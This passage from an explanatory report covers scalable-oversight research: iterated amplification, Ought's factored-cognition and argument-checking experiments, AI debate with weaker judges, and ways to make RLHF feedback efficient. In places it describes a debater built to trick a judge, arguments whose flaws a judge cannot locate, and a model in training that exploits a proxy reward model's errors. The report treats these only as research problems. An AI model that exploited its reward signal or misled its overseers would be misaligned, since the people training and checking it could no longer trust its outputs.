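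In the first project, a model would learn to split school mathematics problems into steps. For example, it would split "find the derivative of f at x = 1" into simplifying f, differentiating it and substituting x = 1. The best ordinary model at the time solved 76 percent of problems like those in its training data but only 50 percent of problems with larger quantities. Splitting might help most with the larger problems. The second project would train a model on the steps computer programs use to break up their tasks.

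A multiplication example in the document shows why distillation can fail. A model can work out 384 × 19 as 300 × 19 plus 84 × 19, and keep splitting until it reaches products it knows. Training on the results might eventually let it give the answer in a single call. But a small network cannot learn to multiply large numbers in one call even from correct answers, and training it on its own answers is generally harder. The number of calls can also grow exponentially with the size of a problem, and no model can compress every such calculation into one call. Go programs get round this by using networks that only approximate perfect play but still play very well.

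The third project would teach the system when to rely on the fast model, which is sometimes wrong. For each problem, the system would make one quick call and then decide whether to run a slower process with many calls. Suppose the system loses 100 points for a wrong answer and 10 points for running the slow process, which is always right. It should use the slow process whenever the quick answer has more than a 10 percent chance of being wrong. This works only if the fast model is well calibrated, which had been one of the aims of the slow-judgment project. The decision has the same form as the one in active reinforcement learning, with computing time in place of the query cost.

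### Do the errors compound?

A model trained on its own assisted answers can also learn its own mistakes and compound them in later rounds. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, illustrates the danger with a system that misbehaves 1 percent of the time. If a task combines ten of its decisions and any one failure spoils the result, the task fails 9.6 percent of the time. If a new model imitates these results and the next round combines ten of its answers, the failure rate rises to 63 percent. After a third round, failure is nearly certain.

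The 2018 experiment showed a mild form of this. Its assisted system was slightly less accurate at each new level of difficulty than X was at the level below, because each hard answer depended on several easier answers being right. In those puzzles, the losses stayed small enough for training to succeed.

Christiano's main reply was to add a step he called reliability amplification, in which three copies of the model discuss a decision and vote on it. If each copy fails independently with probability ε, the probability that two or more fail is about 3ε². Combining ten such decisions raises the failure probability to about 30ε², which is less than ε if ε is below 1/30. A failure rate of 1 percent, for example, falls to about 0.3 percent after one round of voting and combining, and it keeps falling in later rounds.

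The calculation depends heavily on the copies' errors being independent, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Voting can also increase the error rate on a hard question. If each copy is independently wrong 60 percent of the time, a majority of three is wrong about 65 percent of the time. On open-ended questions, three good answers may all differ, so the copies have to identify which proposals are good.

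Christiano also thought that training on rewards, as in ALBA, would tolerate errors better than imitation. If an overseer gives a wrong score between 0 and 1 in one case out of a hundred, the average reward changes by at most 0.01, so an agent would still learn to avoid very bad actions. This argument applies to rare random errors but not to a consistent bias in the overseer, because every model trained on her decisions would share the bias and a vote among them would not reveal it. Christiano's *Prize for probable problems* listed errors that grow with amplification and are hard to control among the obstacles that "might totally kill" his approach.

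Yudkowsky's version of the objection concerns what the imitation gets wrong. He was fairly comfortable with a model that behaved exactly like a trustworthy person but was slightly less clever. He worried much more about a model that merely passed for a person in conversation, because it could differ from the person it imitated in any way that she could not detect. Christiano answered that he did not expect perfect imitation. He hoped that a more capable overseer with access to the model's internal workings could detect harmful side effects, and that other techniques could find situations where the model was likely to fail. He regarded both as hard, unsolved problems.

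Later work has tried to quantify a related idea, in which each AI system oversees a somewhat stronger one. In the numerical examples of *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), such a chain succeeds less than 52 percent of the time when the final system is 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer. On the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players, a 400-point gap means the stronger side should win about ten games out of eleven. The success rate falls further as the gap widens, even with the best number of links in the chain.

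### Models trained on their own work

By 2025, developers were training language models at large scale on the models' own improved output. Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) announced four models, the largest with 671 billion parameters, and credited them to iterated distillation and amplification. VentureBeat's *Deep Cogito goes big releasing 4 new open source hybrid reasoning models* reports that each model works through long chains of reasoning during training and then learns from them. The resulting chains are 60 percent shorter than those of the rival model DeepSeek R1, according to AI News' *Deep Cogito v2*, so the models seem to have learned to do some of the slow reasoning quickly.

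This is closer to AlphaGo Zero than to the pharmacist and her assistants. The model amplifies itself by reasoning, and no person decides how to divide a question or weigh the answers. Christiano had counted on those decisions to convey what people want.

Two smaller experiments measured how performance changed from round to round. Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, gave a four-billion-parameter model two examples of a change to a piece of text and asked it to write a program that makes the change. An exact checker ran each program on further examples, and only programs that passed became training data for the next version. The share of easier tasks the model could solve within eight attempts rose by 6.4 percentage points in one round and 2.3 in the next. On harder tasks, it rose by 3.2 and then 3.9 points.

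Errors did not build up, but the gains did not accelerate either. When Strozzi allowed 64 attempts per task, the original model solved more tasks than the trained one in all four repetitions. Training had made correct answers more frequent without extending the range of problems the model could solve. This is disappointing for a method meant to take a model beyond its initial abilities, although the experiment relied on repeated attempts rather than dividing problems into parts.

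*Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) found larger gains with another model of the same size. Each generation attempted planning problems, and the next generation was trained on a curated selection of those attempts. Within five generations, performance more than doubled in every domain tested, and later models found much longer plans than the original could.

Both experiments filtered out bad work before the next round of training. Strozzi's could do so perfectly because a program either passes or fails, but no such check exists for drug notes. The planning researchers warn that when a public AI service retrains on its own output, users may unknowingly do the filtering by choosing what to keep and share. Each new model then learns from output that the previous round of users liked, so their choices act as a reward that nobody designed.

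## Can slow thinking be divided into short pieces of work?

Alongside the slow-judgment project, Ought asked whether many people, each working for a short stretch, could reach the conclusion of a long deliberation. Unlike members of an ordinary team, none of them would know the overall problem. Ought called this idea factored cognition. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) loosely states the hypothesis that people can solve complex thinking tasks by repeatedly dividing them into subtasks that are understandable, self-contained and easier than the original. A subtask is self-contained if someone can complete it without knowing what it is for. For example, a hard physics problem would have to break down into questions that a person could answer without knowing they concerned physics.

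Ought's *Factored Cognition*, the page that introduces the project, describes a thought experiment in which a person has 15 minutes to answer a question. She can hand tasks to 100 copies of herself, who also get 15 minutes each but work so fast that she has their answers at once. Together they think for about 25 hours. If each copy has 100 copies of its own, the total is about 2,525 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

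It is far from obvious that 10,101 separate quarter-hours of thought can achieve as much as one person thinking for a year. In a May 2018 talk, *Factored Cognition*, Stuhlmüller (2018) asked whether the method could do essentially all important tasks as well as a single person working over time. If so, he also asked whether it could surpass other systematic ways of solving problems, given enough short tasks. He later added that success alone would not make AI systems safe, since developers would still need a way to train them on the results.

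### One estimate, two methods

One Fermi statement from the slow-judgment project is that the population of Moscow, multiplied by the smaller angle in degrees between a clock's hands at 1:45, is less than 15,000,000.

The slow-judgment project would predict Alice's considered answer without reproducing her reasoning. Suppose she says 50 percent after fifteen seconds, and most other volunteers settled near 10 percent after four minutes. A program might predict that Alice will end up near 10 percent too. It needs no knowledge of Moscow or clocks, but it has little evidence to use if nobody has answered the question before.

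Factored cognition rebuilds the deliberation from the inside, with a different person for each step:

1. What is the population of Moscow? About 12.5 million.
2. At what angle is the hour hand at 1:45? It moves 30 degrees an hour, so 1.75 × 30 = 52.5 degrees.
3. At what angle is the minute hand? 45 × 6 = 270 degrees.
4. What is the smaller angle between 52.5 and 270 degrees? The difference is 217.5, so the smaller angle is 360 − 217.5 = 142.5.
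5. Is 12.5 million × 142.5 less than 15 million? No, it is about 1.8 billion.

The statement is false, and anyone who doubts this can check each step. If the second person forgot that the hour hand moves between hours and answered 30 degrees, someone else could correct that one answer. The steps are also better training data than a probability alone, because a model that learns to find the angle of an hour hand can use that skill in other questions.

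Evans and colleagues suggested something similar at the end of their 2018 report on slow judgments. To capture how people deliberate, they wrote, researchers could record the individual steps by asking people to spell out their reasoning or by logging their web searches.

### Question trees and relays

That same month, Ought (2018) published a blunt assessment of the slow-judgment project, which had taken a lot of labour, including about 400 hours of Stuhlmüller's time, for little scientific gain. Two team members had tried to predict the volunteers' slow answers by hand and had done about as well as a simple program. Ought still thought the problem was important, but it put off further work until it could use data from its factored cognition experiments. A new Future of Life Institute grant paid for some of this research. Evans's CV lists it as $225,000 for 2018 to 2021, shared with Stuhlmüller.

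In Ought's basic design, each participant sees one question in a "workspace". She can answer it, make notes or ask subquestions, which go to other people in their own workspaces. The questions form a tree. A question about something too long to include, such as a novel, contains a pointer, a reference that participants can open when they need it. Stuhlmüller pointed out that such a system can run any algorithm, so if it fails on some problem, that must be because people working in short stretches could not come up with the right algorithm.

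In late 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour sessions with its web app Mosaic. Each had 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations, who mostly worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test, and usually had 90 seconds per workspace. One person can answer such a question in 5 to 10 minutes, but Ought (2018) reported that the divided version took at least one to two hours, so the groups finished only a few. Ought believed the groups could learn to solve these questions reliably with more practice and time. It drew no firm conclusion about factored cognition, which seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

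The time limit had made participants frantic, and Ought came to prefer limiting how much they could read and write, for example to 400 characters. It also added "oracles", people with full information who answered the less interesting subquestions so the others could concentrate on the hard ones.

In a second experiment, Relay, programmers worked in sequence instead of in a tree. Each worked on a mathematical puzzle for ten minutes, then left the notes and code for the next person. Goldhaber and Evans report that 103 volunteers spent 48 hours on 40 puzzles and solved four. One of these programmers working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle, or 13 to 60 hours for all 40.

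That comparison is unfair to Relay in some ways. Many chains were short, the volunteers had little practice at working like this, and some could not have solved the puzzles alone. But practice might not fix the problem that occurred in the longest chain. After 41 people had spent a total of almost seven hours on it, the program still had a mistake in a single line, because ten minutes was too short for anyone to understand the code well enough to find it. One participant recalled making the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which he could do without understanding the whole puzzle.

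### Checking arguments one step at a time

In March 2019 Ought began asking participants to evaluate experts' answers instead of producing their own. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku. If experts or AI systems can already produce good answers, no one needs to reproduce their work in small steps. And a model in training can learn from evaluations which of its answers are better, whereas a demonstration is only an example to copy.

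The new experiments were games about album reviews. A judge had to decide what a reviewer thought of an album but could read at most 650 characters, too few for the whole review. Two experts who had read it proposed different answers. One was honest, and the other tried to trick the judge. The judge could ask them up to six questions. Whenever their answers to a question conflicted, another judge chose between the answers in the same way. Nobody could falsify a quotation from the review.

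These trees also grew too large. One ran for more than two months and included 42 subquestions and 195 assignments, spread among 22 people, without reaching a verdict. Ought then had the two experts agree on a single branch to pursue and concede the rest. It acknowledged that it had not yet shown the method to work reliably, and decided to have its own staff devise strategies and test them on much smaller trees.

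"Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time" (Ought, 2020) describes the resulting experiment, which is the most informative of the series. A staff member read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that was either at least 90 percent likely to be true or at least 90 percent likely to be false. The same person then made the best argument they could for the claim, using quotations and, in the longer version, intermediate claims. A colleague added quotations meant to undermine each step. Judges who had not read the review each rated one step without seeing the other steps, and Ought accepted the claim only if every step passed.

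The main analysis covered 49 claims, 24 of them true. Without any argument, the judges' median rating was 50 percent for both true and false claims. With the longer arguments and the most favourable settings, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69 percent. Rejecting every claim would have given 51 percent.

Ought chose those settings after seeing the data, however, and the results depended heavily on them. The settings were which of the judges' ratings to use for each step, from lowest to highest, and how high that rating had to be for the step to pass:

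| Rating used for each step | Rating needed to pass | True claims accepted | Accepted claims that were true | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile (close to the lowest) | 29% | 38% | 90% | 67% |
| 25th percentile | 50% | 50% | 60% | 59% |
| Median | 75% | 25% | 60% | 55% |

Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and requiring every step to pass magnifies the effect of their mistakes. If they accept a sound step nine times out of ten, an argument with four sound steps passes only 66 percent of the time. The experiment also failed to show that dividing an argument further helps, which is the effect that matters most for factored cognition. Accuracy was 69 percent with the longer arguments and 65 percent with the shorter ones, too small a difference to mean much with about 50 claims.

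### From crowds to language models

Ought had always planned to replace its participants with machine learning systems. In 2019 it trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to break questions into subquestions. One example was "Which of the schools that Ernest Rutherford attended was founded last?" The system used Google searches to answer the subquestions, and got about 30 percent of the original questions right. Ought also tested the model on numerical estimates, such as the number of cells in a tiny frog, which can be found by dividing the frog's volume by the volume of a cell. The model chose the same steps as a person 15 percent of the time. Ought called these results weak evidence that the approach was promising.

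Jeff Wu, who helped Ought with that training, was also the lead author of *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), the largest early attempt to save people's reading time by dividing the work. He and his colleagues at OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise short passages, then to summarise groups of those summaries, until a single summary covered the whole book. The people who provided the training feedback wrote and compared summaries of one passage or one group at a time, so they never had to read the whole book, which would take nearly seven hours for a 100,000-word novel at 250 words a minute.

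OpenAI had people read 40 popular books from 2020 in full and rate the summaries on a seven-point scale. Roughly 5 percent of the best model's summaries scored 6, about the average for summaries written by people, and another 15 percent scored 5. Many of the model's summaries read like lists of events. Wu and his colleagues showed that people can train a model on a task without doing the whole task themselves, but the model's summaries were much worse than an ordinary reader's.

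By 2022 Ought described its work as supervising how a system reaches an answer, rather than the outcome. Ought (2022) illustrated the difference with an AI adviser for businesses. An outcome-based adviser learns from financial returns, so it favours decisions that turned out well. A process-based adviser imitates decisions that a human supervisor, using AI tools to evaluate them, judges to be good before their results are known. Ought argued that this suits tasks whose outcomes arrive too late or never, such as long-range forecasts. It also avoids rewarding a system for manipulating its developers' measure of success. Factored cognition supports this kind of supervision by dividing the process into steps small enough for people to supervise.

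There is some evidence from mathematics that slow thinking can be divided into short pieces. In OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, a reward model trained on feedback about each step of a solution was much more reliable than one trained on final answers. OpenAI said it did not know how far the result would extend beyond mathematics, where it is unusually easy to tell whether a step is correct.

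Ought's own application was Elicit, a research assistant for reviewing scientific literature. According to *Ought's theory of change*, it ran on software for combining many smaller language-model tasks into one program. In September 2022 Ought released tools for writing such programs, along with a tutorial, *Factored Cognition*, which calls them "recipes". Elicit shows that dividing work among model calls can be useful. But literature reviews are easy to divide, because a reviewer can ask the same few questions about every paper, so Elicit is weak evidence about problems where nobody knows in advance what the parts should be.

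### What short tasks leave out

Stuhlmüller himself raised the objection that people cannot put everything they know into words. A student halfway through a mathematics textbook solves a problem with habits from earlier exercises. Someone checking a politician's claim may rely on hunches she can't explain. The pharmacist might notice an odd dose in a drug note and remember a trial years ago that used the same dose. If she has only ten minutes and sees only the dose, she may never learn that the memory was relevant.

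He suggested that participants could begin by asking how to approach a problem and build up explicit notes in place of intuition, but he admitted that he wasn't sure how to replace months of learning. He also thought it was acceptable for the method to be extremely wasteful. In iterated amplification, a trained model imitates the result of a huge tree of questions, so nobody has to work through the whole tree. This answers the complaint about efficiency only if the model can learn from a manageable number of examples, an issue he set aside in the talk.

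In one example of lost context from the film-review experiment, the false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations included the words "rich kids" and "brats", which the reviewer meant as insults to immature adults. Remarks scattered through the review made their age clear, but no short quotation did. Ought proposed longer arguments and rebuttals in the critic's own words, but had tested neither when it published the results.

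In another case, the claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims showed that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread. The judges didn't notice that no subclaim showed the politics was the reason for the excitement. The reviewer was in fact excited by the film's artistic treatment of history. At the middle setting in the table above, Ought counted nine false claims that the method accepted, and in eight of them the judges had overlooked missing evidence.

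In those arguments, a more careful judge could have found the faulty step. Longer arguments can be wrong without any step looking wrong, because small risks of error add up, as they do over repeated rounds of amplification. An argument with 100 steps may well be wrong somewhere even if each step seems 99 percent likely to be correct and would pass Ought's test. Even somebody who knows that the conclusion is false may be unable to say where the mistake is. A judge could reject all such arguments, but she would also reject sound ones of the same length.

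Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem. It also affects debate, a method in which two AI systems argue before a judge, who decides which is right. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that a 2025 proposal called prover-estimator debate aims to reduce the risk. One system divides a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true, so the second doesn't have to locate a particular error. The remedy is theoretical, and the experiments below did not test it.

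### Judges who hear a debate

Debate is another way to reduce the work of judging a hard question. If every question in a tree has three subquestions and the tree is ten levels deep, there are 59,049 questions at the bottom. Two opponents can instead follow one disputed subquestion at each level, so the judge needs to consider only ten. Ought's album-review game worked in much the same way when its experts agreed on a single branch. Recent experiments have mostly used a simpler form of debate, in which the judge reads a short exchange from beginning to end.

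Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate helps a weaker AI model judge a stronger one's answers. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, for which they could determine the right answer automatically. One copy of the stronger model proposed a solution and argued for it, and another copy, the critic, decided whether to agree. In the comparison condition, consultancy, the weaker model heard only the proposer. The table shows how many points debate added to the weaker model's macro F1 score, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if debate had no effect.

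| Stronger model and judge | Task | Gain from debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | below 0.001 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | below 0.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | below 0.01 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 0.93 |

With a simpler prompt, the first pair's gain fell to 7.3 points, which was still significant. In the three successful pairs, debate mainly reduced how often judges accepted wrong answers, by 7 to 10 points. They rejected right answers about as often as before. For training, accepting fewer wrong answers is more valuable than rejecting fewer right ones, because a model rewarded for wrong answers learns to produce more of them.

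Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge actually checked the critic's objections. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to summarise its objections without testing them. This explanation is a plausible hypothesis based on only five pairs. Later rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a developer could get most of the benefit from a single critique. These results cover only answers that a program can check.

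Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) also tested people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They ran five experiments with a total of 507 human judges, on scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words. About half the judges started with a false belief about the general subject.

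In the main experiment, the share of right answers rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after the debate (p = 0.028). With a single AI adviser that argued for one statement, the share went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, which is no real change. The debate corrected some people's mistakes, but the final score is modest for a choice between two statements. With about a hundred judges, the average across the five experiments, guessing alone could plausibly produce 57.6 percent.

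Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a related matter after the debate, to see whether the correction carried over. Their accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent. The paper describes this as a benefit that transfers, but a result with a p-value of 1.0 is no evidence of transfer. Accuracy rose more, from 45.8 to 65.3 percent (p = 0.028), when the researchers combined the answers of panels of human judges by weighted voting.

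AI judges gained less consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent after reading the debates (p = 0.044), while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that was just short of significant (p = 0.068). Both already answered most questions correctly, which left less room for a debate to help. Combining several AI judges did not significantly improve their accuracy. When similar models discussed a case, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones, even when the judges with the right answers had been more confident.

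## How much human feedback does a language model need now?

Debate and question trees are meant to make each human judgment more reliable. Developers can also train models to learn more from each judgment, and have become much better at this since 2017. The amount of feedback a model needs now depends mostly on the task. If a program can check the answers, training may need no human labels. For everyday requests, *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) matched the result of 200,000 comparisons with fewer than 20,000. For stories and research plans, which are hard to judge, *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) still needed thousands of detailed evaluations.

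### Comparing clips in 2017

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots without showing the agents the score. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the one in which better things happened. Each choice took three to five seconds.

A reward model learned from these choices and supplied the reward at every step of training. It assumed that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 with probability

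e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂)),

where R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards in the two clips. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which most later work also uses. If the totals are equal, the probability is 50 percent, and if clip 1 is ahead by 3, it is 95 percent. Training adjusts the predicted rewards until these probabilities fit the choices people made. The researchers also allowed for a 10 percent chance that a person answers at random, because people sometimes press the wrong key even when one clip is obviously better.

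People gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the agents' interactions with their environments. With 700 comparisons, agents did nearly as well on eight robot tasks as agents trained on the true reward. The Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, some agents did as well as those trained on the real score, but the one playing Q*bert never got past the first level. A simulated robot learned to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward, from 900 comparisons in less than an hour.

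The 2017 preprint *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* estimates the cost of training on one Atari game at about $25 for computing and $36 for five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage. Christiano and his co-authors concluded that further savings on labels would bring diminishing returns. Their conclusion was reasonable for people watching Pong, but the pharmacist would need five years to get through 5,000 drug notes.

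### Which clips to show, and when

To choose which clips to show people, Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of the comparisons. They drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and showed people the pairs on which the models disagreed most. In some tasks, this gave worse results than choosing pairs at random. They called the method a crude approximation and would have preferred to choose pairs by value of information, which Krueger and colleagues had tried to estimate for single rewards.

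*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) reported that choosing comparisons by disagreement was no better than choosing them at random and slowed training, so the team chose them at random. When an expert also demonstrated the game, agents typically needed half as much human time to reach the same level. However, this benefit was concentrated in four of the nine games, and most of the comparisons in these experiments came from a program that knew the true score.

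The timing of the questions made a clearer difference. When Christiano's team collected all the comparisons at the start, one Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so its rallies went on endlessly. The reward model had learned only from the clumsy play of an untrained agent and was unreliable once the agent improved. Asking first and then stopping is the best plan for a bandit problem, but it fails when the agent keeps reaching new situations. The researchers therefore kept asking but gradually did so less often, about half as often each time the length of training doubled.

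### The price of watching everything

A month later, the Oxford group published a much less encouraging estimate. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, wanted an agent to learn without making a single catastrophic mistake, so a person watched every frame and blocked dangerous actions. A classifier learned to imitate the person's decisions and then took over. The human time required is

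C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time a person needs per observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophe the agent attempts, and N is the number of attempted catastrophes the classifier needs to see. In Pong, where the researchers declared the bottom of the screen off limits, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which comes to about four and a half hours.

The low value of ρ kept the total labelling time down. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to around 100,000. If it had been that high from the start, teaching this one very simple rule would have taken 110 days of non-stop labelling, or more than a year of full-time work. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, the researchers estimated that a human would have to watch for at least a year.

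"Trial without Error" suggested letting the person take breaks while the agent was in familiar situations or far from danger. This is close to active reinforcement learning, in which an agent that fails to ask a useful question about its reward loses some points. The requirement here is much stricter, because one missed question could allow a catastrophe.

The quality of the labels also mattered. In the game Road Runner, the agent found a way to die that the first classifier did not detect. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in their 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the classifier, and the death rate fell to a twentieth of its previous level.

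### Ten times fewer comparisons

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes offline RLHF, which trains a language model on comparisons collected beforehand, from online RLHF, which collects new ones as the model changes. Online training avoids the Pong agent's problem, but developers have to keep raters available throughout.

Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two approaches on a Gemma model with nine billion parameters, using 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and science. In the online version, the model answered 64 prompts at a time, a rater chose between two responses to each, and the program updated both the reward model and the language model before the next batch.

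Earlier online methods tended to improve for a while and then collapse. Training makes a response more or less likely in proportion to p − ½, where p is the predicted probability that it beats the alternative. If p is 0.7 for one response, that response gets a push of +0.2 and the other gets −0.2. The team added a small positive number, called an "affirmative nudge", to both, and the collapse no longer occurred.

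The most efficient version also chose which responses to compare. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 responses, which gives 120 possible pairs. The reward model had 100 small extra networks that each predicted a probability for every pair, whereas an ordinary reward model makes only one prediction per pair. The program picked the pair whose predictions had the greatest variance.

This method separates two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose half the networks predict a 90 percent chance that response A wins and the other half predict 10 percent. The average is 50 percent and the variance is 0.16, so a rater's answer would show which half is right. If all 100 networks predict 50 percent, the average is the same but the variance is zero. Every network then rates the responses as about equally good, so another answer would add little.

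In one example, the prompt was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." A rater's choice between the first two would show at most which wording they preferred.

This version needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match offline training on 200,000. The tenfold gain comes from online training, the nudge and the directed choice of pairs together. Online training with random pairs was already much better than offline training, and Asghari and colleagues attribute a further large gain to directed choice.

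In the experiment, a reward model made all the choices in place of people. It was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and had learned from real human feedback. The same reward model judged the final results, so if the trained model had learned to exploit a flaw in it, that would have counted as an improvement. The simulated choices varied at random, as people's do, but they weren't affected by fatigue or changing standards. In Christiano's robot tasks, real people's comparisons were usually between half as useful and just as useful as a program's. If using real people reduced the gain by a similar amount here, it would still be substantial.

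The researchers also predict that a million comparisons with their method would match a billion offline, a 1,000-fold gain. This is an extrapolation. They fitted the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

to the share of comparisons each method won against the original model after n labels, with separate constants a and b for each method. With 200,000 training prompts and one comparison per prompt, the prediction goes five times beyond the data for the new method and 5,000 times beyond it for the offline one.

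Small errors in b make a big difference in an extrapolation this large. For the gain to grow from 10-fold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million, b has to be about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for the offline one. If the ratio were 1.8, the gain at a million labels would be about 230-fold. That would still be remarkable, but the experiment supports only the tenfold gain.

### Buying expert feedback in rounds

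Ye and Benton studied two tasks that take much longer than a click to evaluate well: writing a 1,000-word short story and planning the best first experiment for an AI alignment research proposal. The expert critiqued each piece in writing and scored it from 0 to 100. A cheaper model, the proxy, learned to imitate the expert and provided the reward in training.

Their first method follows a loop:

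1. The expert evaluates a sample of the model's current work.
2. A program turns some of these critiques into instructions for the proxy, such as a detailed marking scheme.
3. The model trains on the proxy's scores for 50 steps.
4. The expert evaluates about 100 new pieces. If the expert's scores have not clearly fallen, training continues with the same proxy.
5. If they have fallen, the model has begun to exploit the proxy's errors, which researchers call over-optimisation. Training stops and the loop starts again with fresh expert feedback.

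The second method fine-tunes the proxy on the expert's full critiques. These proxies were harder to exploit, so the researchers could update them on a fixed schedule, every 250 to 800 steps, without waiting for the scores to fall.

Ye and Benton measured each method by the share of the possible improvement it achieved. They defined the maximum as the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 evaluations and raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. The table gives this share and the reduction in expert evaluations for each method.

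| Proxy | Qwen3-8B, stories | Claude Haiku 4.5, research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Same instructions as the expert | 8% | 39% |
| Instructions based on expert critiques | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on fewer critiques | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on more critiques | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

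Better instructions helped the weaker model, Qwen3-8B, but not Haiku. Nearly all of Qwen's improvement came in the first round. This method used most of its expert evaluations to choose between sets of instructions and to check for over-optimisation. A marking scheme used only ten critiques, but finding which of 20 schemes agreed best with the expert took hundreds more evaluations.

Fine-tuning worked much better, and the written critiques were essential. A Qwen proxy trained only on the expert's scores became unreliable within 200 steps of every update, while a proxy trained only on the critiques did as well as one trained on both. A pharmacist who has spent two hours checking a note should therefore write down what she found, since that takes little extra time and seems more useful than her score.

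Here too, language models stood in for the expert, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans. Both were considerably stronger than the model being trained, as a human expert would be, but Ye and Benton acknowledge that real experts' preferences are more complicated. They tried only two tasks and ran each method once or twice.

### Does it matter which items people judge?

Ye and Benton also tested whether choosing pieces carefully makes better use of the expert's time. They compared random selection with choosing pieces that the proxy scored inconsistently and choosing pieces on which proxy and expert disagreed most. Neither alternative improved the proxy's agreement with the expert. Two marking schemes written from the same critiques differed more than the averages for the three selection methods did. The test used a pool of only about 100 pieces and only the method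 based on instructions. Choosing by disagreement could not have saved any expert time, because the expert had to evaluate every piece before the program could rank them.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for comparisons, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. Across several models with up to seven billion parameters, selecting pairs gave no consistent advantage over picking them at random, and it made each round of training take about 20 times as long. Selection made training more stable for one fragile model, Gemma-2B. Its average accuracy on standard tests hardly changed with selected pairs, but dropped by roughly 10 points with random pairs because some runs collapsed.

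Different selection rules may explain why these findings seem to contradict Asghari's. Oh and colleagues first kept the prompts on which the model's responses were least predictable, then took the pairs of responses that the model rated furthest apart. If the model rates one response far above another, the rater's choice may be easy to guess. Asghari's program instead looked for pairs for which its networks predicted different outcomes. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, so their result is weak evidence against selection in general.

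Random choice, the alternative to selection, also works better for some tasks than others. In many of the 120 pairs of answers to a simple question, both answers may say the same thing, so a random pair often wastes the rater's time. A long critique of a randomly chosen story will nearly always contain something useful. Selection should therefore help most when feedback is brief and many of the possible questions are redundant.

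A simulation by Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, fits this explanation. They gave 100 items hidden values and compared ways of recovering those values from noisy pairwise choices. Their best method borrows from Swiss chess tournaments, in which players meet opponents with similar scores. It favours pairs whose predicted outcome is closest to 50–50, which are those with the largest p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that the first item wins. It needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, whereas the standard method with random pairs needed more than 17,500 to do better.

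That saving is impressive, but the conditions were ideal for it. With 2,500 comparisons, each of the 100 items is compared 50 times. A language model in training constantly produces new responses, and a rater may see each one only once. The simulation included neither a language model nor human raters. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos also point out that each round of a tournament depends on the results of the previous one, while a developer can prepare random pairs in advance.

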